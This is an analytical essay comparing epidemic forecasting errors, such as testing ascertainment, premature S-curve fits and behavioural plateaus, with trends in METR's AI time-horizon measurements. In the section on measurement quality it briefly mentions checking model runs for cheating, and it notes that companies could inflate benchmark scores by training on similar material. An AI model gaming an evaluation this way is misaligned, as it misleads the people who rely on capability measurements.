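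Suppose infections double every 6 days, a growth rate of 0.693 / 6 = 0.1155 per day. Testing is also expanding, so the share of infections that get recorded doubles every 14 days, which adds 0.693 / 14 = 0.0495 per day. Recorded cases then grow at 0.1650 per day and double every 4.2 days.

Over four weeks, infections would grow about 25-fold. A forecaster who extended the trend in recorded cases would expect about 102-fold growth, and would overestimate infections by a factor of four if they took recorded cases as a measure of infections. The forecast could be right for recorded cases for a while, but only as long as ascertainment keeps doubling, and ascertainment can't exceed 100%. If it started at 10%, it would reach 100% in about 46 days. The doubling time of recorded cases would then lengthen from 4.2 days to 6 with no change in the epidemic, and a forecaster could easily mistake this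 for the first sign of a peak.

Ascertainment, the share of infections that tests detect, can also fall when infections outgrow a fixed supply of tests. If that share halves every 14 days, infections that double every 6 days appear to double every 10.5 days, and the forecast undershoots.

If a constant share of infections is recorded, recorded cases grow at the same rate as infections. Recording one infection in ten instead of one in two makes the count one-fifth as large but does not change the doubling time. The CDC's fixed correction for unreported Ebola cases therefore could not cause or correct an error in the growth rate.

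Ascertainment changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. American laboratories went from a few thousand tests a day in the second week of March 2020 to more than 100,000 a day by the end of the month. That month's growth in confirmed cases therefore came partly from increased testing, but we can't tell how much from the test counts alone, because laboratories also ran more tests as more people fell ill. Hospital figures had a similar problem. The US government required about 6,000 hospitals to submit dozens of data items, but according to Rosenfeld and Tibshirani, it took until December 2020 for nearly all of them to comply. A national total of their submissions would have risen as more hospitals reported, even if the number of patients had stayed constant.

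A change in definition can make a count jump overnight. On 12 February 2020 the Chinese province of Hubei began counting patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory test, which added more than 13,000 cases to a single day's figures. A forecaster can correct such a jump by recounting the earlier days under the new definition. Gradual changes in definition are harder to detect because they look like real growth in the number of cases.

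### Release dates and unreleased models

The same algebra that applies to counts also applies to a time horizon, or any other measurement, that is wrong by some factor. The trend has the right slope if the factor is constant, but is too steep if the factor grows over time.

Dates are the first thing to check in AI trends too. METR plots each model's horizon against its public release date, and the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues likewise covers public models. Companies have models for some time before releasing them. If that gap is constant, the public trend has the right slope but lags behind what companies have, as deaths lag behind infections. If the gap were six months and horizons doubled every 131 days, the best unreleased model would have a horizon about 2.6 times as long as the best public one.

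A changing gap distorts the trend according to the same formula as reporting delays. If companies become more cautious or secretive and the gap grows from three months to nine over two years, L′ is 6 / 24 = 0.25, and a true doubling time of 131 days appears as 175 days. Competition that pushes companies to release models sooner would make progress look faster than it is.

Epidemiologists can sometimes ask patients when their symptoms began, but outsiders who ask an AI company the equivalent question can't expect a full answer. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining that the details might help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. AI forecasts are therefore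 subject to the same error from dates, but forecasters have little to correct it with. They can still avoid treating the latest public model as the current frontier, and widen their range for the slope if release policies seem to be changing.

### Late and selective measurements

METR's measurements also take time. METR says it typically needs at least one to two weeks to set up a model, run it on every task several times and check for cheating. The delay after a model's release varies a lot. METR posted a horizon for o3 on the day OpenAI released it, but took about eleven weeks to add Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the spring of 2026 it still had none for the recent models Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

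A delay in measuring new models resembles right truncation but distorts the trend less. Missing reports make a daily case count too low, whereas a missing model doesn't move the other points, so the line ends early but doesn't bend down. The delay is more misleading on a chart of the record so far, because the record can't rise until somebody measures a new model. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's original plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR's next major update came 196 days later. At a doubling time of 131 days, the best horizon would have grown almost threefold in that time, while the record on the old chart stayed flat.

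A chart that counts models would have this problem in full. If someone plotted the number of models released each quarter that pass an eight-hour horizon, the last quarter would always look weak. A nowcaster could use METR's dated log of additions to correct for this, but only roughly, because the delays are so uneven.

The measured trend also depends on which models METR tests. METR warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited staff and prioritises evaluations that inform judgements of risk. Skipping a strong model lowers the measured frontier for a while, and could change the slope of the trend if it happened more often in some years than in others.

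METR's studies of how much AI speeds up programmers show clearer evidence of selection. They used randomised trials to compare how long tasks took developers with and without AI. Experienced open-source developers were slower when they used early-2025 models. In the follow-up, some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

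Ascertainment in such a trial probably falls as the speed-up from AI grows. As AI gets better, developers will want to keep more work out of a trial that might forbid them to use AI, so the trial will miss more of the speed-up. A forecaster who drew a line through several such trials would then underestimate how fast the benefit was growing. METR now considers this trial design unreliable and is looking for others, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

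### Changed task suites

The ascertainment rule shows why the post-2023 doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when METR enlarged its suite in January 2026. METR ran 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks, so the old and new estimates for the same model can be compared:

| Model | Released | Old suite | New suite | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
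| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

None of these models changed, but the new suite lowered the older models' estimated horizons and raised the newer models'. The ratio of new estimate to old therefore grew with release date. It rose from 0.65 for the first GPT-4 to 1.55 for GPT-5, doubling about every 700 days. Adding that growth rate to the old trend gives a doubling time of 134 days, very close to METR's 131. The agreement is partly luck, because other pairs of models from the table give 111 to 146 days.

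METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the new suite better. A time horizon always depends on the set of tasks used to measure it, so neither suite gives a "true" doubling time in the way that a complete count of infections would. Whether the tasks resemble real work is a separate problem.

METR's longest trend, which starts in 2019, has a doubling time of 196 days with either task suite. But METR couldn't run GPT-2 and other early models on the new tasks, so it joined their old estimates to the new ones. An epidemiologist who joined two case definitions this way would at least want to see a period in which both were in use. METR has such an overlap from 2023 onwards, in the 14 models it re-tested.

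The November 2026 update changed the tasks again, adding some that would take people far longer and some that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The drop from 131 days to 110 may be acceleration, but a change of tasks in January had moved the figure by even more. Comparing the two figures therefore requires testing the same models on both sets of tasks.

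### Too few long tasks

The quality of METR's measurements also varies with task length, which matters because the newest models' scores depend on the longest tasks. In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks covered that range. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could improve its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

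By early 2026, the best models had reached task lengths for which there were even fewer test tasks. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. When a model can solve most of the longest tasks available, there is little evidence of where it would start to fail. The suite had no tasks over 30 hours, and METR later marked any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

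With so few long tasks, seemingly minor choices have large effects. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite. Most models' horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to a little over 7, almost entirely because of a handful of machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of machine learning work.

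In another check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had really failed, and its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Failing easy tasks can therefore lengthen a model's horizon. A steep curve would put the chance of success near 100% on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve slope more gently and cross 50% at a longer task length.

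Several of these problems affect some models more than others, so they can bias the trend as well as widen the error bars. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's statistical code inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. Correcting it lowered the recent horizons by up to 20%. In terms of the ascertainment rule, the multiplier had been growing, which made the trend slightly too steep.

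Errors in the human times probably bias horizons in the same direction. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. A task can rank among the longest in the suite because it is long or because somebody overestimated it. The longest tasks are therefore likely to be shorter than their labels, which makes horizons too long for models whose estimates depend on those tasks.

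To estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths, METR added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to data with no noise. The horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed. For Opus 4.6, the horizon fell by 25 to 40% on average, with METR's standard method giving 7 hours 38 minutes. METR cautions against relying on these numbers, and couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

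Even so, a correction to only the latest models can substantially change a recent trend. The horizon rose from 121 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 115 days. With the lower figure for Opus 4.6, it doubled every 154 days. A line through two models is a crude fit, but a forecaster who infers acceleration from the last few points is making much the same calculation.

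### The reanalysis of METR's human times

METR's main method treats each task's human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, drops this assumption. It allows for the small number of attempts behind many of the times, for failed attempts, and for tasks that no human completed, whose times METR had estimated another way. The extra uncertainty widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The possible 2.3-fold shift in the horizons would occur if the people METR timed had all been too fast or all too slow, by about as much as individuals typically differ in speed.

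Both results follow from the ascertainment rule. In METR's formula, the chance of success depends only on t/h, the task's length divided by the model's horizon. Multiplying every task length by 2.3 therefore multiplies every horizon by 2.3 and leaves the fit unchanged. Because the error is a constant factor, the doubling time stays the same.

Including people's failed attempts raises METR's time horizons by an almost constant factor, so it barely changes the trend. METR had left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But when somebody gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, and including such attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Even if the smallest increase fell at the start of a two-year trend and the largest at the end, that would add only a fifth of a doubling to the five and a half expected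 with a doubling time of 131 days.

Even with a reliable slope, the level matters, particularly when forecasting a date. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, or about 500 days at one doubling every 131 days. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the date by 50 days. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the level equals 1.2 doublings and moves the date by about 157 days. The slope error has the larger effect only for targets more than 12 doublings away.

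METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would bias the slope of the trend. Experts finish sooner, so the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones. Newer models are measured mostly against hard tasks, so their horizons would also be too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the recorded one. If the people timed on eight-hour tasks worked 1.5 times as fast as those timed on five-minute tasks, a recorded rise from five minutes to eight hours would really be a rise to twelve hours, and a doubling time of 131 days would become 120. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without data on who attempted which task, and has asked METR for that data.

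Such a bias matters less over a longer trend. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) argues that errors which vary with task length can't change the long-run doubling time much, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000. That is more than 13 doublings, so even an error that grew to a factor of two across the whole range would change the slope by only about 8%. A year at the 131-day rate contains fewer than three doublings, so the same error over that year would change the slope by more than a third. METR also credits its own Tom Cunningham with the point that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

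## Choosing between an exponential and an S-curve

A forecaster with accurate data can measure the growth rate so far, but not how long the growth will last. An exponential keeps growing at the same rate, while an S-curve starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Every epidemic ends up on something like an S-curve, so forecasters may be tempted to look for the start of a bend in the latest few data points, or to assume that one must be close.

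### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) × e^(−rt))

N₀ is the starting value, r is the early growth rate and K is the ceiling. It is convenient to measure time in units of 1/r, called time constants. A time constant is about 1.44 doubling times, or 4.3 days for an outbreak that doubles every three days. Here are three curves that start at 100 with the same growth rate:

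| Time constants | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1,971 | 2,005 | 2,009 |
| 5 | 12,900 | 14,600 | 14,800 |
| 7 | 52,300 | 98,800 | 110,000 |
| 9 | 89,000 | 448,000 | 810,000 |
| 12 | 99,400 | 942,000 | 16.3 million |

After three time constants, the two curves with ceilings differ by less than 2%, although one will level off at ten times the total of the other. Real case counts are not accurate enough to distinguish them.

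A logistic curve's growth rate is r(1 − N/K), where r is the initial rate, N is the number of cases so far and K is the ceiling, so the rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already filled. At 1,971 cases out of 100,000, it is only 2% lower than at the start. The ceiling is therefore K = N/s, where s is the proportional fall in the growth rate so far. With 5,000 cases and a 5% fall, the ceiling is 100,000. But if the data are too noisy to distinguish a 5% fall from 10% or from none, the ceiling could be anywhere from 50,000 to infinity. Statisticians call a parameter like this weakly identifiable, because very different values fit the data about equally well.

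METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons, because small differences in the data would produce "wildly different asymptotes". It also calls the logistic a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing. That goes too far, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling fits steady exponential growth as well as an exponential does. Steady growth rules out only nearby ceilings. If a forecaster would have noticed a 20% fall in the growth rate and hasn't seen one, a logistic ceiling must be at least five times the latest value, but the data put no upper limit on it.

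The date of the inflection point is less uncertain than the ceiling. A logistic curve reaches that point, where the daily increase is largest, at half its ceiling. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection point by only 2.3 time constants, or ten days for the outbreak that doubles every three days. If growth really is logistic, a forecaster who can't tell whether an outbreak will infect 100,000 people or a million might still be able to predict roughly when daily infections will peak.

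Real epidemics also turn because people change their behaviour, which makes the date harder to predict. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) added confinement to the SIR model, so that susceptible people could withdraw from contact and later return. Confinement suppresses an outbreak only above a certain strength, and weaker measures merely slow it down. When Castro and colleagues fitted the model to COVID-19 in Spain, they could not tell from a slowdown in new infections when the peak would come, or even whether the measures were strong enough to suppress the epidemic. Their predictions were reliable for a short time, after which the possible paths diverged extremely fast. The same thing happened with synthetic data that contained no errors, so bad data were not the cause. Castro and colleagues concluded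 that forecasters can give only probabilities for the outcomes.

### How IHME's first model bent too early

Since early data can't supply a ceiling, anyone who fits an S-curve has to get one from somewhere else. For its first COVID-19 model, IHME relied on Wuhan, the only city where the epidemic had already run its course. Findl and Suárez (2021), in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, explain how the curve fit worked. IHME assumed that cumulative deaths in each place would follow

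D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

where p is the final death toll, β is the date on which daily deaths peak, and α sets how sharply they rise and fall. The error function, erf, is an S-curve that climbs from −1 to 1. Its slope is a bell curve, so the model's daily deaths rise and fall symmetrically. The modellers fitted p, α and β to reported deaths, and used Wuhan's experience to estimate how social distancing would affect the date of the peak.

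IHME had a good reason to expect the curve to bend early. Its director, Christopher Murray, objected that other groups' transmission models showed exponential growth until everyone was infected, whereas social distancing had brought a much earlier peak in Wuhan. He was right that a peak was near. IHME expected daily deaths in the US to peak on about 12 April 2020, and *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (Shefrin, 2020) puts the actual peak at the same time.

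The forecast of total deaths was much worse. The formula puts exactly half of all deaths before the peak, because when t equals β, the error function is zero and D is p/2. The US had recorded 26,922 deaths by 15 April, just after the peak, which implies a total of roughly 54,000. IHME fitted each location separately and forecast 60,308, with almost no deaths after 5 May. *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* (James, Salomon and colleagues, 2021) reports that the count passed 60,000 before the end of April and stood at more than 125,000 by 1 July. IHME had expected about 33,000 deaths after 15 April, but there were at least 98,000 in the next eleven weeks.

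Deaths in many places stayed near their peak for a while and then declined much more slowly than they had risen. Findl and Suárez give Spain as an example. In an update on 17 April, IHME replaced the single bell curve with a weighted sum of 13 bell curves whose peaks were two days apart, which allowed a slower decline. On 4 May it roughly doubled its forecast, to 134,475 deaths.

IHME's forecasts assumed that social distancing would continue, and Murray publicly warned on 12 April that reopening too soon would lead to more deaths. But reopening can't explain why the forecast of 60,308 deaths was too low, because deaths passed that number in April. Many states began to reopen only at the start of May, and any extra deaths would have come weeks later.

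Shefrin found that actual deaths stayed inside IHME's 95% range at first, then rose above it and remained there. On 27 March, the range's upper limit for New York was 26,444 deaths, but the state had 31,125 by 22 June. Ranges like these allow for uncertainty about p, α and β, but not for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. James and colleagues note that the model reportedly influenced the White House's deliberations, so an undershoot this large could do harm.

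### The S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues made a similar choice for AI. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to their time horizons. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Kwa and colleagues had tried a similar curve for METR and found an inflection point far in the future.

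Only three of the 15 models (Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) came out after 6 June 2025, so the evidence for a bend came from very few points. Ge and colleagues also measured errors in a way that gave those points most of the influence.

They minimised the squared error of the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises the squared error of its logarithm. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of five minutes, when METR measured two seconds, is wrong by a factor of 150, but its squared error is only about 25 square minutes. If the same curve gives GPT-5 a horizon of 117 minutes instead of 137, it is only 15% too low, but the squared error is 400 square minutes. With natural logarithms, the squared errors are about 25 for GPT-2 and 0.025 for GPT-5. A curve fitted to the raw horizons can therefore get years of early growth badly wrong and still have a small total squared error, as long as it passes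 close to the last few models.

The logarithmic scale suits these data better, because uncertainty in the horizons is proportional to their length. METR says its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. For GPT-5 that would mean anything from about 70 minutes to four and a half hours. The differences in fit that Ge and colleagues report are much smaller:

| Curve | What the fitting method used | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
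| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple S-curve | horizons | 27 | 5 min |
| Two S-curves combined | passes and failures on tasks | 204 | 14 min |
| METR's exponential | logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 min |
| Two flexible curves (splines) combined | passes and failures on tasks | 512 | 23 min |
| Two exponentials combined | passes and failures on tasks | 2,875 | 54 min |

The paper gives no unit for these errors, but it must be square minutes. If it were minutes, a typical miss would be five hours, which is longer than GPT-5's entire horizon. The simple S-curve has by far the lowest error, but it is the only curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to the quantity they used for scoring. The method of fitting matters about as much as the shape. The error of METR's exponential is about one-eighth that of the pair of exponentials, and the error of the simple S-curve is about one-seventh that of the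 pair of S-curves.

Every score is also in-sample: Ge and colleagues tested each curve on the same models they had used to fit it. A curve with more adjustable parameters can always get closer to the points it was fitted to. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this, call the comparison unfair, and say that continued exponential growth is plausible. They describe their aim as showing how fragile exponential forecasts are rather than making a rigorous forecast of their own.

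Their S-curve still implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists the horizons METR had published by August 2025 for models released close to the inflection point: 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. The ceiling should therefore be between three and four hours.

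Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the paper's 15 models, had already passed the S-curve's ceiling. METR published a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for it in December 2025, and AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, cited that figure a month before the paper came out. Even with a four-hour ceiling, the S-curve would miss the figure by about 50 minutes. The square of that error is 2,500, about six times the sum of the squared errors for the 15 models.

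Fifteen days after the date on the paper, METR posted its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours after a correction in early March. By then METR had changed its task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives at most 6.2 hours. Opus 4.6's estimate is above that, and so is METR's estimate after correcting for noise in the task lengths, 7 hours 38 minutes, but the bottom of the model's confidence interval is 5.3 hours. One model with such a wide interval might not be enough to reject a ceiling, but in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new set of tasks.

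Ge and colleagues had a better argument. They treated an AI model's capability as the product of two technologies, each following its own S-curve. One is the base language model. The other is reasoning, meaning training a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Their fit put the inflection point for base models on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Their projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

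Several S-curves multiplied together can look like an exponential for a long time, because a new technology takes off as an old one levels off. The airspeed record rose this way through propellers, turbojets and ramjets, until it stopped at about 3,500 km/h. On this view, long exponential growth in AI does not guarantee more, because continued growth depends on someone inventing the next technology.

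Multiplying S-curves that are all present from the start can't make the growth rate rise. The product's growth rate is the sum of the components' growth rates, and a logistic curve's growth rate always falls. The growth rate can rise only if a new component is added, as reasoning was in 2024. Ge and colleagues leave open whether another breakthrough of that size will come, and say curve fitting can't answer the question. The levelling-off their model projected for the second half of 2026 hasn't appeared in METR's measurements.

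### Evidence that growth has sped up

The doubling time was shortening at the date of the supposed inflection. A logistic curve's proportional growth rate at its inflection point is half what it was at the start, so the doubling time should have been twice as long by June 2025. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. The latest figure, from Kinniment and colleagues, is about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

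These figures come from different periods and sets of tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is stronger evidence. It used one version of METR's suite throughout, along with Epoch's own capabilities index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems. For each of the four measures, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models and checked how well each curve predicted the later ones. They then added one more observation to the fit and repeated the test. They scored the curves mainly by their prediction error over the next six months.

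Progress on three of the four measures had clearly sped up since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted those three measures best. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. For the time horizon, a straight line means exponential growth, because Epoch used its logarithm. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the current growth rate remains uncertain.

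Unlike Ge and colleagues, Epoch AI scored its curves on AI models that had not been used to fit them. But none of its eight curves levels off, so the test did not include S-curves. Two of the eight allow the slope to change partway, so they could have detected a slowdown. The test is therefore evidence against a slowdown before April 2026, but it provides little evidence about a later one.

Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that AI companies haven't focused their recent training on these conditions. The three measures on which progress did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and give the model feedback during training.

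Steady exponential growth seems to be more widespread than acceleration. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from other groups' benchmarks and found no area where progress was clearly slower than exponential. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were doubling every two to six months. Those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. Self-driving horizons were doubling more slowly, about every 20 months. A forecaster who has established that growth is exponential therefore still needs the right rate for the task in question.

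Naam disputes that the recent speed carries over to real work. He notes that a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, reconstructed from benchmark scores for 1 September 2026, is 133 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its own internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. If that continues, forecasters of real work will need a slower trend than METR's. But four months at one company is too short a record to show a bend in the curve, and staff may give AI harder work as the models improve, which would hold the measured horizon down.

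The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing a new evaluation, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse on those. One round of results isn't enough to estimate a growth rate, so nobody can yet say whether performance on these tasks follows an exponential, an S-curve or neither.

### How long an unexplained trend lasts

Some forecasters will conclude that they don't understand AI progress well enough to say what would stop it. For them, the blogger Scott Alexander proposes Lindy's law as a default in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The law says that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but his essay includes a mock hall of fame for people who saw an S-curve too soon. Ge and colleagues take first place, ahead of forecasters of solar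 power and the UN demographers who keep predicting that falling birth rates will flatten out.

He dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes it seven years old, and gives it a 22% chance of ending within the next two years. The figure follows from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. Let f be the fraction of its life that has passed, which is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the trend is t years old, its total life is t/f. It has more than y years left if f is less than t/(t + y), and the probability of that is

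P(more than y years left) = t/(t + y)

With t = 7 and y = 2, this is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves 22% for an earlier end.

The same formula shows how imprecise the rule is. The chance of surviving another seven years is 7/14, so seven years is the median. The middle half of the distribution runs from 2.3 to 21 years, and the middle 95% from about nine weeks to 273 years.

Alexander's phrase "on average" doesn't fit this formula, which makes the average remaining life infinite because of the small chance of enormously long ones. Squaring the 7/9 makes the average seven years, but it also raises the chance of an end within two years from 22% to 40%. The rule as people usually state it is compatible with either percentage.

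The starting date matters more, and the rule doesn't specify which one to use. Alexander says that AI has been improving dramatically since at least GPT-1, which he places in 2017, and starting there would lower the 22% to 18%. But he also says the rule predicts when a trend will change shape, based on the time since it last did so. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that the AI trend last changed shape when reasoning models arrived. Counting from o1-preview, which was 18 months old in March 2026, t = 1.5 and the chance of another change within two years is 57%. That change could be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

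People also tend to notice a trend once it has become dramatic, rather than at a random moment, and that may be late in its life. Searches for "Exponential Ebola" surged in the weeks before the 2014 epidemic peaked, so many of the people who applied Lindy's law to Ebola that autumn would have expected months more growth just as growth was ending. If people are also noticing the AI trend late, 22% is too low.

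Lindy's law does badly on epidemics in general. The outbreak that doubles every three days has reached 102,400 infections after thirty days. Under the rule, it has an even chance of growing at that rate for at least another thirty days, which would bring it to 105 million infections, more than the population of the United Kingdom. The rule is for people who know of no limit on a trend, so Alexander would not use it here. He says the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what produces it, and gives epidemics as a case where forecasters can, since they can estimate how many people are susceptible.

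It also gives only a duration, and the level reached by the end of it depends heavily on the growth rate. If horizons start at 27 hours and double every 110 days for seven years, they grow about ten-million-fold, to tasks that would take one person more than 100,000 working years. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, they reach a little over 100 working years. Both figures are hard to interpret, so the median duration shouldn't be converted into a median forecast of capability.

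Even so, the argument is a good reply to anyone who is confident that the bend is happening now. Without evidence about what causes an S-curve's inflection point, there is no particular reason to place it in the present. But the disagreement with Ge and colleagues is smaller than the mockery suggests. They wrote that a plateau in the near future was plausible, and most people would call a 22% chance plausible.

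### Known and unknown ceilings

An epidemiologist can't infer the ceiling from an early curve either, but knows that it can't exceed the population. The United States has about 330 million people. Once 102,400 of them have caught a virus, the total can double fewer than 12 more times, so doubling every three days can't continue for more than five weeks. The real ceiling is usually far lower because people change their behaviour, and IHME wrongly thought it knew how much lower. Still, a forecaster can correctly predict that a fast-growing epidemic will slow within weeks.

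No such count exists for AI capability. Computing power, money, electricity and training data all have limits, but nobody knows how long a time horizon a given amount of them can produce, and a new technique can change the answer, as reasoning did. For the airspeed record, an engineer could at least have calculated a ramjet's maximum speed. AI forecasters can locate only the limits of their tests. METR's earlier suite couldn't measure horizons reliably above 16 hours, so a flat line there would have shown that the suite lacked hard enough tasks. Before accepting a bend as real, a forecaster should check that it also appears on harder tasks.

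The warning against estimating a ceiling from early data applies to AI as well as to epidemics. But the expectation that growth will soon slow does not apply to AI, because in epidemics it comes from knowing the size of the population.

How much the choice of curve matters depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. The table starts from a 27-hour horizon and an underlying doubling time of 110 days, with ceilings chosen only for illustration:

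| Ceiling | After 110 days | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 270 hours | 49 hours | 142 hours | 248 hours |
| 2,700 hours | 53 hours | 247 hours | 1,350 hours |
| None | 54 hours | 269 hours | 2,690 hours |

For the next few months, a forecaster can extend the exponential without deciding between the curves, since even the low ceiling changes the forecast by only about 10%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements. At two years the forecasts differ by a factor of eleven, and no analysis of the existing data points can narrow that gap. A two-year forecast should therefore assign some probability to each of several ceilings and some to there being no ceiling, based on what the forecaster knows about the inputs to AI progress.

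## Allowing for responses to the trend

A trend can also change because people react to it. In the basic SIR model, an epidemic slows only as people become immune, but in 2020 COVID-19 deaths levelled off in many places where most people were still susceptible. The model leaves out behavioural feedback, in which people cut their contacts as an epidemic worsens and resume them as it eases. Companies, governments and investors react to AI progress too, but some of their reactions speed it up.

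### How caution turns a peak into a plateau

Suppose people follow the daily death count and see less of each other when it rises. The economist Cochrane (2020), in *An SIR model with behavior*, made transmission fall exponentially with daily deaths:

β = β₀ × e^(−αd)

β₀ is the transmission rate before anyone reacts, d is daily deaths per million people and α is the strength of the response. The effective reproduction number becomes

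Re = R0 × S × e^(−αd)

While few people are immune, S is close to 1 and drops out. Deaths stop growing when Re reaches 1, which happens when e^(αd) equals R0. Taking logarithms gives the level of daily deaths at that point:

d* = ln(R0) / α

If deaths are below d*, people relax and deaths climb. If deaths are above it, people take more care and deaths fall. Deaths therefore settle near d*, even though almost everyone could still catch the disease.

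Cochrane assumed an R0 of 5 and a response that would cut the reproduction number to 0.5 at 50 deaths per million per day. α is then ln(10)/50, or 0.046, and the plateau is 35 deaths per million per day, about 11,500 a day in a country the size of the United States. With a response five times as strong, the plateau is 7 per million, or 2,300 a day. Re is 1 on both plateaus, so daily deaths can be high or low when the reproduction number is near 1.

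The plateau is more sensitive to people's reactions than to how contagious the virus is. Halving α doubles it, while doubling R0 from 2.5 to 5 raises it by only 76%. A plateau also appears without the exponential formula. Weitz, Park and colleagues divided transmission by 1 + (d/c)^k in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* (2020), where d is the death rate, c is the death rate that halves transmission, and k sets how abruptly people react. Their plateau is c × (R0 − 1)^(1/k). With an R0 of 3, the plateau is twice c for a gradual response (k = 1) and 1.2 times c for an abrupt one (k = 4).

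Immunity eventually ends the plateau, but this can take years. When a share S of the population is still susceptible, Cochrane's plateau is ln(R0 × S)/α, which reaches zero when S falls to 1/R0. At 7 deaths per million per day and Cochrane's fatality rate of 0.8%, 875 people per million catch the virus each day, so infecting a tenth of the population takes almost four months.

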